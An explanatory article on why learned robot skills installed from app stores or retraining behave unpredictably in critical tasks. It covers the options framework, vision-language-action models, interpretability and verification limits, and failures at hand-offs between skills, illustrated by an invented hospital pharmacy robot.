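# Unpredictable behaviour of newly installed robot skills in critical tasks

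## Robot skills, skill packages and critical tasks

A robot skill is a controller for one kind of task, such as opening a door, climbing stairs or grasping a glass vial. Manufacturers traditionally delivered robots with their skills already installed, but owners increasingly add skills later by downloading them from a store, retraining old ones on new data, or having another AI system write them as programs. A new skill must work with cameras, motors and other software that its developers may never have used, in rooms they have not visited. No test beforehand can cover every shelf, every kind of lighting and every other skill that might run just before it, so some of its behaviour appears only when the robot is at work. This matters little if the robot is dancing in an empty hall, but someone can get hurt if it handles medicines or shares a factory floor with people.

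### The parts of a skill

A standard formal description of a skill comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, wanted a way to reason about courses of action that last longer than a single motor command. They called such a course of action an option and gave it three components, written ⟨I, π, β⟩:

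- the initiation set I, which contains the states from which the option may start;
- the policy π, which gives, for each state, the probability of each possible action;
- the termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

An option can start in any state in its initiation set I. Once it starts, the policy π selects an action and the world moves to a new state. The option then ends with probability β; otherwise, π selects another action and the process repeats. For an option called "open the door", the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the termination condition is that the door is open, and the initiation set excludes any state without a door.

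Another example in the same paper is more relevant to installation. An engineer writes a docking policy for a mobile robot and defines it only for positions from which the battery charger is in sight. Those positions are the initiation set, and β equals 1 as soon as the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. The policy need not be defined outside that region, so its behaviour there is unspecified. A policy can also end without succeeding. In Sutton and colleagues' example of a policy that moves an arm to a set position, the policy also ends if an unexpected event carries the arm outside the policy's domain.

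These ideas are harder to apply to a real robot, which has only estimates of its state. "The charger is in sight", for example, is the output of a vision program, which can be wrong. When the policy is a neural network trained on demonstrations, often no one has written down the initiation set. In practice, it is the range of situations that the training happened to cover well enough.

The framework also covers composition, or running several skills in sequence. Composing options *a* and *b* means following *a* until it ends and then *b* until it ends, but skipping *b* if *a* ends in a state outside *b*'s initiation set. A hand-off between skills can fail when the robot's software does not check this condition and starts *b* from a state that *b*'s developers never prepared for.

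### What a skill package contains

A skill package is the unit that the owner installs. It contains the skill and a description of its inputs, outputs and permissions. The skill can be a recorded motion, network weights or program code, and these differ a good deal in what an outsider can check before installing them.

A recorded motion is a list of joint positions over time, often taken from a human performer by motion capture. In principle it is the easiest content to check, since anyone with the file can plot every pose in advance, but buyers seldom get the file in that form. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, compared 77 systems and graded the packages in robot stores as sealed. The robot's movement also depends on a controller, called a tracker, that turns the recording into motor commands, because a humanoid that merely copied the joint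 angles could easily fall over. *ProtoMotions GTP*, a published tracker for the 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid, is a network trained by reinforcement learning, so even a fixed dance may be carried out by learned software.

Network weights are the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. The largest skill packages made up of weights are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. One part of a VLA encodes the scene and the instruction, and another part, the action head, converts the result into motor commands. An inspector can read the format of the inputs and outputs, but has to run the network to see how it behaves. Jena and colleagues write that nobody can edit, audit or recombine a VLA's competence after training. This is slightly overstated, since developers do retrain such networks, but the new weights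 are also unreadable.

Program code is the most open of these contents because an engineer can read it, compare it with the previous version and restrict it to approved commands. Language models write more and more of it. In May 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face opened a store for its low-priced Reachy Mini robot with about 200 apps, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026). Anyone can add an app, and an AI agent can generate one; the company's chief executive said he had built an office receptionist in under two hours. Code can be readable and still behave unpredictably. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do something harmful, and Jena and colleagues point out that a skill's effect depends on the scene in which it runs. A program may contain the plain command "grasp the cup" but rely on a vision network to identify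 the cup.

The same survey distinguishes at least five ways roboticists use the word "skill", from a pattern inside a network to a priced product in a shop. Of these, only code was at once open to inspection, adaptable after creation and easy to combine with other skills. Only the packaged app and the shop product were easy to distribute, and these are the forms a buyer can examine least.

### The host system

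The host system is everything already on the robot that a skill must work with: sensors, planner, motion controllers, other skills and safety functions. Typically, cameras, joint encoders and force sensors deliver measurements, which perception software uses to estimate the positions of the robot and the objects around it. The planner then selects the next skill to run. That skill computes a movement, and the motion controller converts it into motor torques. Safety functions, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, can override the movement whichever skill is running.

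In the options framework, a planner is a policy over options. It picks one of the options available in the present state, waits until that option ends, and picks again. Engineers can write these choices by hand or have a network learn them. Jacobs, in *A startup taught humanoid robots to retrieve packages, climb stairs*, describes how the Swiss firm Flexion Robotics uses the learned approach. Its robots practise single skills in simulation, such as opening doors, climbing stairs and carrying objects. A separate model learns the steps of a task and their order from videos of people, and then calls the skills. In one demonstration, a humanoid received a single instruction to fetch a parcel, took the stairs and a lift, unpacked the contents and put them in a drawer. Because such a planner learns how to order the skills, a newly installed skill may run after predecessors that no engineer listed.

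The step from skill to motor deserves a closer look, because the skill package holds only half of it. The University of Southern California's PSI Lab has published *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, a set of weights for the 31-joint Unitree H2 humanoid that has run only in simulation. Fifty times a second the network outputs 31 plain numbers, one for each joint. These are not angles. The host has to convert them:

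target angle = default angle + network output × action scale

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × actual velocity

The torque calculation runs 200 times a second, so each network output is used in about four calculations. The developers set the action scale at a quarter of the joint's maximum effort divided by its stiffness. If a joint is at rest in its default position, an output of 1 therefore produces a quarter of the maximum effort. If the host's scale is twice as large, the same weights in the same situation produce half the maximum effort, even though the network and any test results attached to it are unchanged.

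These constants are in a separate program file from the exported network, and the layout of the inputs is in a third file. The *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy* page warns that a wrong action scale will produce behaviour unrelated to the reported results. It also explains that a file with "g1" in its name is for the H2, not the G1, because the label refers to a component inside the network. Porting the training software from the G1 had already required corrections to body names, a reversed ankle chain and the numbering of the wrist joints.

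This description is careful by the standards of published weights, and it includes where the policy failed. In simulation, the full-body mode completed 93.8 per cent of 500 test motions, and runs broke off about three times as often when the motion involved crouching as when it stayed upright. But the page supplies only one of the three components of an option, the policy. The installer has to work out the other two, which are the poses from which the policy may safely start and the conditions under which it should stop in real use.

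### How skills reach robots now

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, began public testing of UniStore, a store of actions for humanoid robots, in December 2025. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot* (Liao, 2025) lists three actions at the start: a set of comic movements, a twist dance and a Bruce Lee routine. Users can install an action from a phone with one click and upload models they have trained themselves. The store opened fully on 7 May 2026. According to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem*, it then worked only with the G1, required a minimum system version and offered dancing, boxing and striding. Rambler's *Unitree открыла маркетплейс навыков для гуманоидов и робособак* lists 24 actions and says the store also supports the H1 humanoid and two four-legged models. The conflict over which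 robots are supported matters to buyers because a motion made for one body is not guaranteed to work on another.

OpenMind, an American software company, opened a robot app store early in 2026 that is not tied to one manufacturer. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported five apps at launch, for robots from ten makers. Developers define an app largely through configuration files for OpenMind's own operating system, so what is installed is more like program code than a recording. The company's founder, Jan Liphardt, expects thousands of apps, including some for nursing and home safety. In *Another App Store For Robots Launches, Will Have ‘Thousands Of Apps’*, Koetsier found sentries, companions and selfie assistants in the early catalogue, but no apps yet for dishes or laundry.

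Jena and colleagues concluded in August 2026, based on UniStore, that marketplace skills are still fixed playback. The robot replays what the package contains, and nothing in the package detects that the kitchen, gripper or object differs from the one its author used. This is a fair description of dances and boxing moves, but it was already too broad as a statement about every store. El.kz lists OpenMind apps that detect intruders or follow a user around, which a recording cannot do. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their survey rests on one vendor's marketplace.

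In a newer case, the Chinese firm LimX Dynamics launched a skill store on 30 November 2026 with a demonstration on stage. Its founder asked a humanoid for the water on a table, and the robot could not comply. After he added a grasping skill from the store, the robot picked up the water and handed it to him, as 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026) reported. LimX says the robot adjusted its own posture during the grasp, without remote control, according to 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026). One success at a company's own launch does not show how often the grasp fails. It does show that a firm is selling skills that respond to what is in front of the robot, and a buyer can no longer learn what such a skill will do by watching it once.

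Jena and colleagues found no accepted standard for signing a robot skill, attesting who made it and from what data, or auditing that claim later. LimX says that a skill enters its store after passing verification, but it is harder to establish what a store's verification involves. For UniStore, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree shifts toward a humanoid robot platform with app store* lists as open questions how Unitree manages versions and what validation a behaviour must pass before it reaches a working robot. Common rules may come, as Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan* (2026) mentions plans by the manufacturer AgiBot for shared technical interfaces and joint testing.

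### Which tasks are critical

The concern is with learned skills in hospitals, factories, vehicles and homes, rather than with a catalogue of dances, which needs no elaborate safety case. Companies have taken the first steps in that direction. Global Times describes a humanoid in a Luxshare electronics plant that receives orders from the factory's management system, collects materials and delivers them. When one robot has learned a skill, the German firm Neura Robotics stores it in the cloud and transfers it to the customer's other machines, Inc. Russia reports, so a flaw in that skill would reach those machines too.

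A critical task is one in which a failure can cause serious or irreversible harm. This working definition does not come from a safety standard. Applying it requires judging how bad the worst plausible harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and whether the danger ends if the robot stops. Harm is irreversible here if no repair, replacement or treatment can make up for it, so breaking a mug that can be replaced cheaply does not count.

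The question about stopping is included because an emergency stop is the usual response to a misbehaving machine, but it is wrong for some tasks. A robot arm bolted to a table can generally freeze in place, but a humanoid on one leg cannot do so without falling. At the Computex trade fair in June 2026, a Neura humanoid walked on stage carrying a tray of Qualcomm equipment and soon fell over backwards. According to Inc. Russia, Qualcomm blamed a connection failure that had triggered the robot's safe-fall mode. Neura's main humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. Where stopping does harm, it belongs on the list of failures and can make an otherwise non-critical task critical.

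A task includes the place and the people in it, so a dance that is not critical in a clear space becomes critical beside a crowd, even though the skill package is the same. TechEBlog's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot App Store* relays Unitree's warning to keep at least two metres away during high-intensity routines such as Bruce Lee, and a caution about uneven floors. If people keep that distance, a missed step damages the robot and perhaps the floor. If children are within reach of a kick, a failure can cause someone to lose an eye, and cutting the power mid-kick drops a machine of about 35 kilograms among them.

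A warehouse pick is usually not a critical task. If a fixed arm in a fenced cell drops a carton of shirts, the loss is small and the shirts can be replaced. The arm can also stop at any moment without making matters worse. The task becomes critical if people walk through the cell or the carton holds something toxic.

A surgical step meets every criterion for a critical task. A cut in the wrong place can kill and cannot be undone. If a robot stops while holding a bleeding vessel closed, it may have to keep holding, because letting go would harm the patient. "Stop" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and someone has to decide beforehand what the instrument should do when the skill ends early.

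### A pharmacy robot

In this invented example, a hospital pharmacy owns a robot with one arm on a wheeled base, a camera at the wrist and a two-fingered gripper. For a year it has taken boxed medicines from open shelves and put them in trays for the wards. Its planner calls separate skills for driving to a shelf, picking a box, scanning a label and placing the box in a tray. The pharmacy now wants the robot to handle glass vials from a closed cabinet as well, so it buys a skill from an outside supplier.

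The new skill is a neural network that the supplier trained on demonstrations at a cabinet in its own laboratory. The skill may start when the cabinet door is open, the gripper is empty and the wrist camera has the requested vial in view. Its policy takes the camera image, the joint positions and the vial's position as input, and outputs arm and gripper movements. The skill ends when the gripper holds the vial clear of the shelf, or after 20 seconds without success. The package requests permission to move the arm and the gripper but not the wheels.

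The task is critical because a mistake can harm a patient or a pharmacist. The gripper may pick up the neighbouring vial, and if the label check misses the mistake, a patient receives the wrong drug, which can't be removed once given. The gripper may also crack a vial of a chemotherapy drug and expose the pharmacist who cleans up. Stopping the robot is safe during most of the movement, as long as the gripper keeps its hold. If the gripper opens when it loses power, a stop that cuts the power while it is carrying a vial drops the vial.

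The supplier reports good results from its laboratory, but the hospital's cabinet has a different door and a brighter lamp. The skill that places things in the tray has only received cardboard boxes. The pharmacist would like to know what the new skill will do before she lets it move a real vial, perhaps in stages and at first under supervision.

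## What it means that a skill's behaviour cannot be predicted

Nobody knows for certain what the new vial skill will do in the pharmacist's cabinet. That can mean at least four things: the skill acts randomly from run to run, it reacts strongly to tiny differences, nobody can explain what it does, or nobody has tried it in this situation. A skill can be unpredictable in one of these senses but not the others. The remedies also differ. More trials help with an untested situation, for example, but do not explain why the skill behaves as it does.

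### Four senses of "unpredictable"

A skill is random if it can act differently in exactly the same situation. The options framework allows for this because its policies give a probability for each action. Some VLAs also have randomness built in. For example, π0.5 generates each movement from random noise, so two runs from the same camera image can differ. This randomness can be harmless. Suppose the vial skill sometimes reaches in from the left and sometimes from the right, and the supplier has tested both approaches thoroughly. The pharmacist cannot predict which one the skill will use next, but she has good reason to expect that either will work.

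A skill is sensitive if a tiny change in the situation changes its behaviour a lot. A skill can be sensitive without being random. For example, a program might grip a vial from the side if the gap to its neighbour is at least 12 millimetres, and from above if the gap is smaller. A difference of a tenth of a millimetre can then produce a quite different movement, but anyone can read the rule and test both cases. Neural networks can be sensitive without containing a rule that anyone can read. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe a VLA that put a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. They also cite an earlier benchmark in which slightly displaced objects cut the success rate of two other VLAs to zero on every task in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks,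 while π0.5 succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time.

Behaviour can also be very regular but unexplained. The vial skill might grip vials by the neck a thousand times in a row without anyone knowing why. The pharmacist can predict the next grip with some confidence as long as nothing changes. She loses that confidence when the hospital switches to vials with longer necks, because nobody can tell her whether the grip depends on the neck, the label or the height above the shelf.

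Finally, a skill may simply be untested in some situation. An engineer can calculate every pose of a recorded motion in advance, but perhaps nobody has run the one trial that would show whether the robot's elbow clears a half-open cabinet door.

An average success rate does not remove any of these uncertainties. Suppose the supplier reports that the skill succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts. Each attempt might carry an independent 5 per cent risk of failure, in which case nobody can predict which vials it will fail on. Or the skill might always succeed with clear glass and always fail with brown glass, and 5 per cent of the supplier's vials were brown. Anyone who knows this rule can predict every run, but someone who knows only the average will expect success each time and be wrong about every brown vial. If 30 per cent of the hospital's vials are brown, the same skill will succeed there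 only 70 per cent of the time.

Real policies can have success rates that differ nearly this much between conditions. Grant and colleagues ran SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on LIBERO tasks that involve picking out an object. It succeeded in 11 of 12 episodes with the correct instruction and in none of 500 with an empty instruction, so an average over both conditions would not describe its performance in either.

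### An argument with four premises

The case against full prediction of a learned skill goes as follows:

1. No complete specification exists to check the skill against.
2. Nobody can read the skill's behaviour off its weights.
3. Tests sample only some of the situations that the skill can meet.
4. Installation changes the situations that the skill does meet.

Therefore nobody can fully predict, before installation, how the skill will behave afterwards.

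Each premise rules out one way an engineer might predict the skill's behaviour: comparing the skill with a full description of correct behaviour, working out its actions from its inner workings, trying it in every situation, or assuming that the supplier's record will continue. The argument does not depend on randomness, so it also applies to a skill that always does the same thing in the same situation. It concludes only that the behaviour cannot be fully predicted. An engineer may still know that the arm stays below a certain speed, or that the skill usually works in a particular cabinet.

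### What a specification leaves out

A formal specification states required behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check it. For the vial skill, an engineer might write that the grip force must always stay below five newtons, and that within 20 seconds the gripper must hold a vial clear of the shelf. Logics with operators for "always" and "eventually" can express both conditions. But a skill that grabs the wrong vial and sweeps three others onto the floor can still satisfy both, because they don't specify which vial to pick or require the others to stay in place.

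Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. A robot whose only goal is to keep returning to its charging station does best by never leaving it. Engineers can add more conditions, but in a hospital the list has no obvious end. Some conditions depend on facts the robot can only estimate, such as which drug is in the vial. Manganaris and colleagues observe that comprehensive specifications become harder to write as a system becomes harder to model, and robots act in a continuous world that they observe only in part.

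Ordinary software rarely has a complete specification either, and hospitals use plenty of it, so premise 1 alone does not set learned skills apart. Learned skills differ in how engineers can test them without one. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out that a conventional software service has deterministic logic behind a declared interface, so a developer can give it a fixed input and check the answer. With a learned skill, they argue, developers have to judge each new version statistically, from trial episodes. A partial specification is still useful, because an engineer can check the force limit even if nobody finishes the rest.

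### Looking inside the black box

A black box is a system that people can judge only by its inputs and outputs. A sealed package from a robot store is literally a black box, because the buyer cannot open it. A VLA with published weights is one in a looser sense, because anyone can see its three billion weights but no single weight corresponds to an instruction such as "grip the vial by the neck". Grant and colleagues contrast this with traditional robots, where engineers can inspect the models of movement and control. They write that when a VLA makes a robot fail, there is no principled way to understand why other than watching it.

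A network with fixed weights is deterministic, which is the simplest objection to calling a skill's behaviour unpredictable. An engineer who saves the camera image and the random noise can run the network again and get the same movement, with small exceptions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that different programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. The difference matters only when an output lies very close to a boundary.

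The weights determine what the network does with any given input, but to predict next month's behaviour from the weights, the engineer would also need next month's inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and if each value has 256 levels, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits. Most of these images look like static and will never occur, but nobody has a list of the rest. Each movement also changes the next camera image, so a small error in one predicted image can make every later prediction worse.

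A more ambitious objection comes from interpretability, the study of what a network represents internally and how it uses those representations. Researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it runs, and look for patterns that correspond to something a person can name. If they could find the rules by which a VLA chooses its actions, they could use them to predict what it would do in situations nobody had tested.

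Grant and colleagues made one of the largest attempts so far, with five VLAs, one simpler policy for comparison and more than 420,000 runs, nearly all in simulation. In their main experiment, they recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then gave it a different task in a different scene and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones at every step. Over 1,968 such episodes, the robot followed the old task's path 99.6 per cent of the time. It reached for where the old object had been, regardless of what was there now. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. In two other models the effect was much weaker, at 52.1 and 57.0 per cent.

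A test on a real arm gave a similar result for one model and one pair of tasks. The arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 runs in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, and sometimes closed its gripper on air.

These results suggest that π0.5 stores a movement as a path to fixed coordinates, which would help explain why small displacements cause failures. They are weaker evidence of how the policy selects a movement, because the researchers overwrote layers near the end of the network's 18-layer action part, where the movement is probably almost complete. Without the overwriting, the real arm did go to the displaced object, so an engineer who knew only about the stored coordinates would have predicted the wrong movement.

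Knowing what a network represents is not enough to predict what it will do. Grant and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the activations of each model that takes instructions to tell which kind of instruction the model had received, with over 99 per cent accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 29 of 30 runs.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller parts that a person could name in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They gave a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if the description was true at least 90 per cent of the times the feature became active, and they rechecked this on new runs. Then they held single features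 at a high value to see whether the robot's movement changed as the name implied.

In OpenVLA, a VLA with seven billion weights, this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. In π0.5 the features also controlled the arm, but in reverse. Strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction reduced that movement from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the name is still correct and that π0.5 encodes its decisions in reverse. Even so, someone who relied on the name would have expected the movement to increase.

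In simulation with π0.5, an alarm based on the named features caught 99 per cent of failures and went off in 3 per cent of successful runs, but the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. A language model using the features to describe what had gone wrong identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and in 3 of 8 on a real robot. The features are useful for investigating a failure, but these results do not show that they can predict one.

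It is also unclear how far such dictionaries can improve. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that a policy can complete a task without any general understanding of it, so researchers should not assume that its features will separate cleanly. Even a close reconstruction can omit information the robot needs. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with a reconstruction averaged over the planned movement, it captured more than 95 per cent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The missing variation contained the information the robot needed to distinguish approaching an object from handling it.

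### Reading code and comparing versions

Premise 2 is considerably weaker for program code, because an engineer can read the code, compare versions and work through an untested case. Qin and colleagues read their own code and found that it never used a setting meant to shift objects by up to five centimetres during training. The program stored the number and passed it from one part to another, but did nothing else with it. The simulator still varied where the objects started, but without this extra shift. Someone reading the trained weights would have had no comparable way to notice that the shift was missing.

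A readable program is less of an advantage if it relies on a vision network, but it would still leave the hospital with less to check. The pharmacist's engineer could see from the program that the arm always retreats before it turns, and concentrate on checking whether the camera finds the right vial.

When a supplier retrains a network, nobody can tell from a list of changed weights which behaviour changed. Even the same training method can produce very different skills. Qin and colleagues trained a controller for a simulated task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole. They ran the training three times, changing only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. After each of 20 rounds of training, they tested the controller in 30 episodes. The best success rates of the three runs were 73.3, 23.3 and 70.0 per cent. The weakest run stayed below 14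 per cent for the first 19 rounds.

The seed set the network's starting weights and the sampling during learning, but sensor noise and the placement of objects varied independently of it. The spread therefore reflects chance in the whole training process. It comes from three simulated runs by one research group, using reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much a skill trained on demonstrations would vary. Still, it shows that a test report applies only to the weights that were tested. If the supplier retrains the vial skill, even with the same training procedure, the hospital cannot assume that the old report describes the new version.

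### Proofs instead of tests

Premise 3 is true of nearly all testing. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that conclusions drawn from simulators depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent real use. Formal verification can avoid this dependence on sampling because one proof can cover infinitely many situations. An engineer chooses a range of inputs and a property the output must have, and a tool calculates whether any input in that range can violate the property.

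Take a controller with a single artificial neuron:

speed = max(0, 2a − b)

Suppose *a* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *b* between 0 and 0.2. The lowest possible speed is 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.2. This shows, without a test, that the speed stays below a limit of 1.5 for every possible pair of inputs.

Larger networks are harder to verify because a tool can fail to track how the neurons' values are related. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges will calculate that it lies between −1 and 1. Exact methods avoid this error but require a lot of computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) explains that researchers therefore often use tools that are sound but incomplete, meaning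 that everything they prove is true but they fail to prove some true statements. For a robot, the tool must also account for how each action changes the next input, which requires a model of the robot and its surroundings.

The problems in the 2026 verification competition give an idea of the scale:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 6 |
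| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Controller for taxiing an aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The organisers set problems of these sizes, but a tool could run out of time on any of them. The largest network is an image classifier, not a robot policy, and the problem is to determine whether small changes to an image's pixels can make it misclassify the image. The taxiing controller uses camera images, but another network generates them from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that stand for changes in the surroundings. A proof about the controller covers only those artificial images, not everything a real camera might see. The drone proof concerns a network that approximates the drone's motion. π0.5 has almost 15,000 times as many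 parameters as the taxiing network.

Besides size, a network's design can prevent verification. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools accept only fairly simple networks, in which signals pass straight from one layer to the next. Modern robot policies often use transformers or build up their movements from noise. Current tools often cannot analyse these designs, although researchers have begun to extend the tools to handle them. A proof also needs a precisely stated property, and some properties are hard to specify. A limit on joint speed is easy to state as a range of numbers, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show that the gripper holds the vial the pharmacist ordered.

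### What installation changes

The hospital's cabinet usually differs from the one in the laboratory, which makes the supplier's record a less reliable guide. Engineers call such a difference between training or testing and real use a distribution shift. Besides the door and the lamp, the arm's starting pose may also be new, because another skill drives the robot to the cabinet.

Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to weaken in practice. A factory could copy the supplier's test cell, including the lamp and the floor markings, and the supplier's success rate would then largely apply there. The hospital could run its own trials at its own cabinet. Either step makes the tested situations more like the real ones, though the match may last only until someone replaces the lamp or orders a different brand of vial.

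The skill can also make its working conditions differ from those of its trials. Each vial the robot removes leaves a gap on the shelf, and the gripper may nudge neighbouring vials into positions where no pharmacist would put them. By the afternoon, the skill may face an arrangement that did not exist during the morning's trials. The engineer cannot know in advance which arrangements to test without already knowing how the skill behaves.

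## Hand-offs between separately trained skills

The skills that run before a new one also affect which situations it has to handle. In the pharmacy, one skill drives the robot to the cabinet before the vial skill starts, and another puts the vial in a tray afterwards. All three may work well in their developers' tests and still fail when run in sequence, because each starts from whatever state the previous one left.

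Suppose the driving skill ends when the base is within five centimetres of its mark, which was always good enough for boxes on an open shelf. The supplier of the vial skill recorded every demonstration with the robot in exactly the same spot. If the base now stops four centimetres to the left, the wrist camera views the cabinet from an angle that appears in none of the demonstrations. The grasp may then fail even though the driving skill has met its ending condition and the vial skill's start conditions hold (the door is open, the gripper is empty and the vial is in view).

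The next hand-off, from the vial skill to the placing skill, has a similar gap. The vial skill ends once the gripper holds the vial clear of the shelf, even if the vial hangs at a slant. The placing skill has only lowered cardboard boxes, and it may press the rim of a slanted vial against the tray. The vial skill also ends if its 20 seconds run out, so whichever skill the planner calls next may have to start with the arm still inside the cabinet and the fingers around a vial's neck.

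With learned skills, engineers often know neither the initiation set of the next skill nor the states in which the previous one will end. Those end states depend on where the previous skill itself started, so an error at one hand-off can carry over to the next. (Skills can also clash because they command the same arm at once or act on late data, but that is a timing conflict in the host system.)

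### The arithmetic of a sequence

If each of three skills succeeds in 95 per cent of its own tests, a simple estimate for the whole sequence is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

or 86 per cent. This assumes that each skill does as well after a hand-off as it did in its own tests. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of hand-offs leave the robot in a state from which the next skill succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. The success rate of a skill that follows a hand-off is then

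0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

The first skill has no predecessor and keeps its 95 per cent, so the estimate for the sequence becomes

0.95 × 0.82 × 0.82 ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. More than a third of all attempts fail, although every supplier can truthfully report a success rate of 95 per cent.

With these invented figures, the pharmacy would gain more from better hand-offs than from better skills. If the suppliers raised each skill's success rate to 99 per cent in its own tests and the hand-offs stayed as they were, the sequence would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. If the skills stayed at 95 per cent and the share of bad hand-offs fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the sequence would succeed about 80 per cent of the time.

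Multiplying the rates also assumes that the skills fail independently, which may not be true. If all three skills failed only with the same brown vials, the sequence would succeed 95 per cent of the time, because all three would fail on the same runs. The engineer can't tell from the three success rates whether the failures are independent.

### Training skills to fit together

Roboticists have known about this problem since at least 2009, when George Konidaris and Andrew Barto proposed skill chaining, which builds a sequence of skills backwards from its goal. The robot first learns a skill that reaches the goal from nearby, and it also learns from which states that skill succeeds. Those states become the target for an earlier skill, and the process repeats until the chain extends back to where the robot begins. Each skill is therefore trained to end where the next can start.

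Skill chaining suits a robot that learns the whole sequence itself. It is less useful to a supplier who has never seen the hospital's placing skill, because the supplier cannot use that skill's start states as a target.

When one skill ends in states from which the next can't start, developers can retrain either skill. They can train the later skill to start from more varied states, but it may then also end in more varied states, which makes the following hand-off harder. They can also train the earlier skill to end in a more suitable state. T-STAR, a 2021 method, does this through terminal-state regularisation, which gives the earlier skill extra reward during training for ending in states similar to those from which the next skill can start.

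More recent methods also check the hand-off while the robot is running. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. Sequential Dexterity uses a learned function to estimate whether switching to the next skill is feasible, and Value-Informed Skill Chaining bases the decision on an estimate of the reward the robot can still obtain from its current state. Other researchers try to work out the missing start and end conditions. In BLADE, a language model extracts them from demonstrations that people have annotated in words. SymSkill (2025) learns the conditions and the skills together and tries to recover when a step goes wrong.

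According to Qin and colleagues, all these methods assume that the skills stay the same once the sequence is built. Installing a new skill breaks this assumption. If the hospital replaces its placing skill, the vial skill will still end in states that suited the old one.

### Replacing one module at a time

Qin and colleagues tested what happens when only one part of a sequence changes. In their main task, two simulated robot arms fit a peg into a hole. The task has four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own neural network, or module. They trained each module four times, changing only the random seed, to imitate a supplier who retrains a skill. This produced 16 modules in four complete sets, labelled A to D in the table below.

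They first let each module control the robot alone for a whole episode. The reach module from set D completed the task in 88 of 100 episodes, and none of the other 15 modules managed more than 32. Then they exchanged modules between the sets, one phase at a time, and ran every combination from the same 100 starting positions. These are the success rates, in per cent, after they exchanged the reach module:

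| Other three modules from | Reach module A | Reach module B | Reach module C | Reach module D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 16 | 13 | 28 | 68 |
| Set B | 29 | 19 | 48 | 74 |
| Set C | 8 | 0 | 31 | 77 |
| Set D | 17 | 12 | 40 | 71 |
| *None (reach module alone)* | *5* | *3* | *27* | *88* |

Set B, for example, succeeded in 19 per cent of episodes with its own reach module and 74 per cent with D's. Set D's success rate fell from 71 to 12 per cent when it received B's reach module. Yet the twelve changes average about a quarter of a percentage point, so an engineer who looked only at the average would conclude that retraining the reach module makes no difference. A hospital installs one particular version in one particular robot, and the resulting change can be much larger than the average.

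Exchanging modules in the other phases mattered much less. The average success rates for the four versions of a grasp, lift or place module differed by at most 16 points, compared with about 62 points for the reach modules.

A module's success rate when run alone was a good guide to how it would do in a sequence. The four reach modules rank in the same order in the bottom row of the table as in the column averages above it. To check whether this was a coincidence of the four training runs, Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of D's reach module with those of each of the other versions, in steps of 10 per cent. Near-even blends failed almost completely when run alone, and the sequences containing them failed too. Over 33 such points, the correlation between the two success rates was 0.94.

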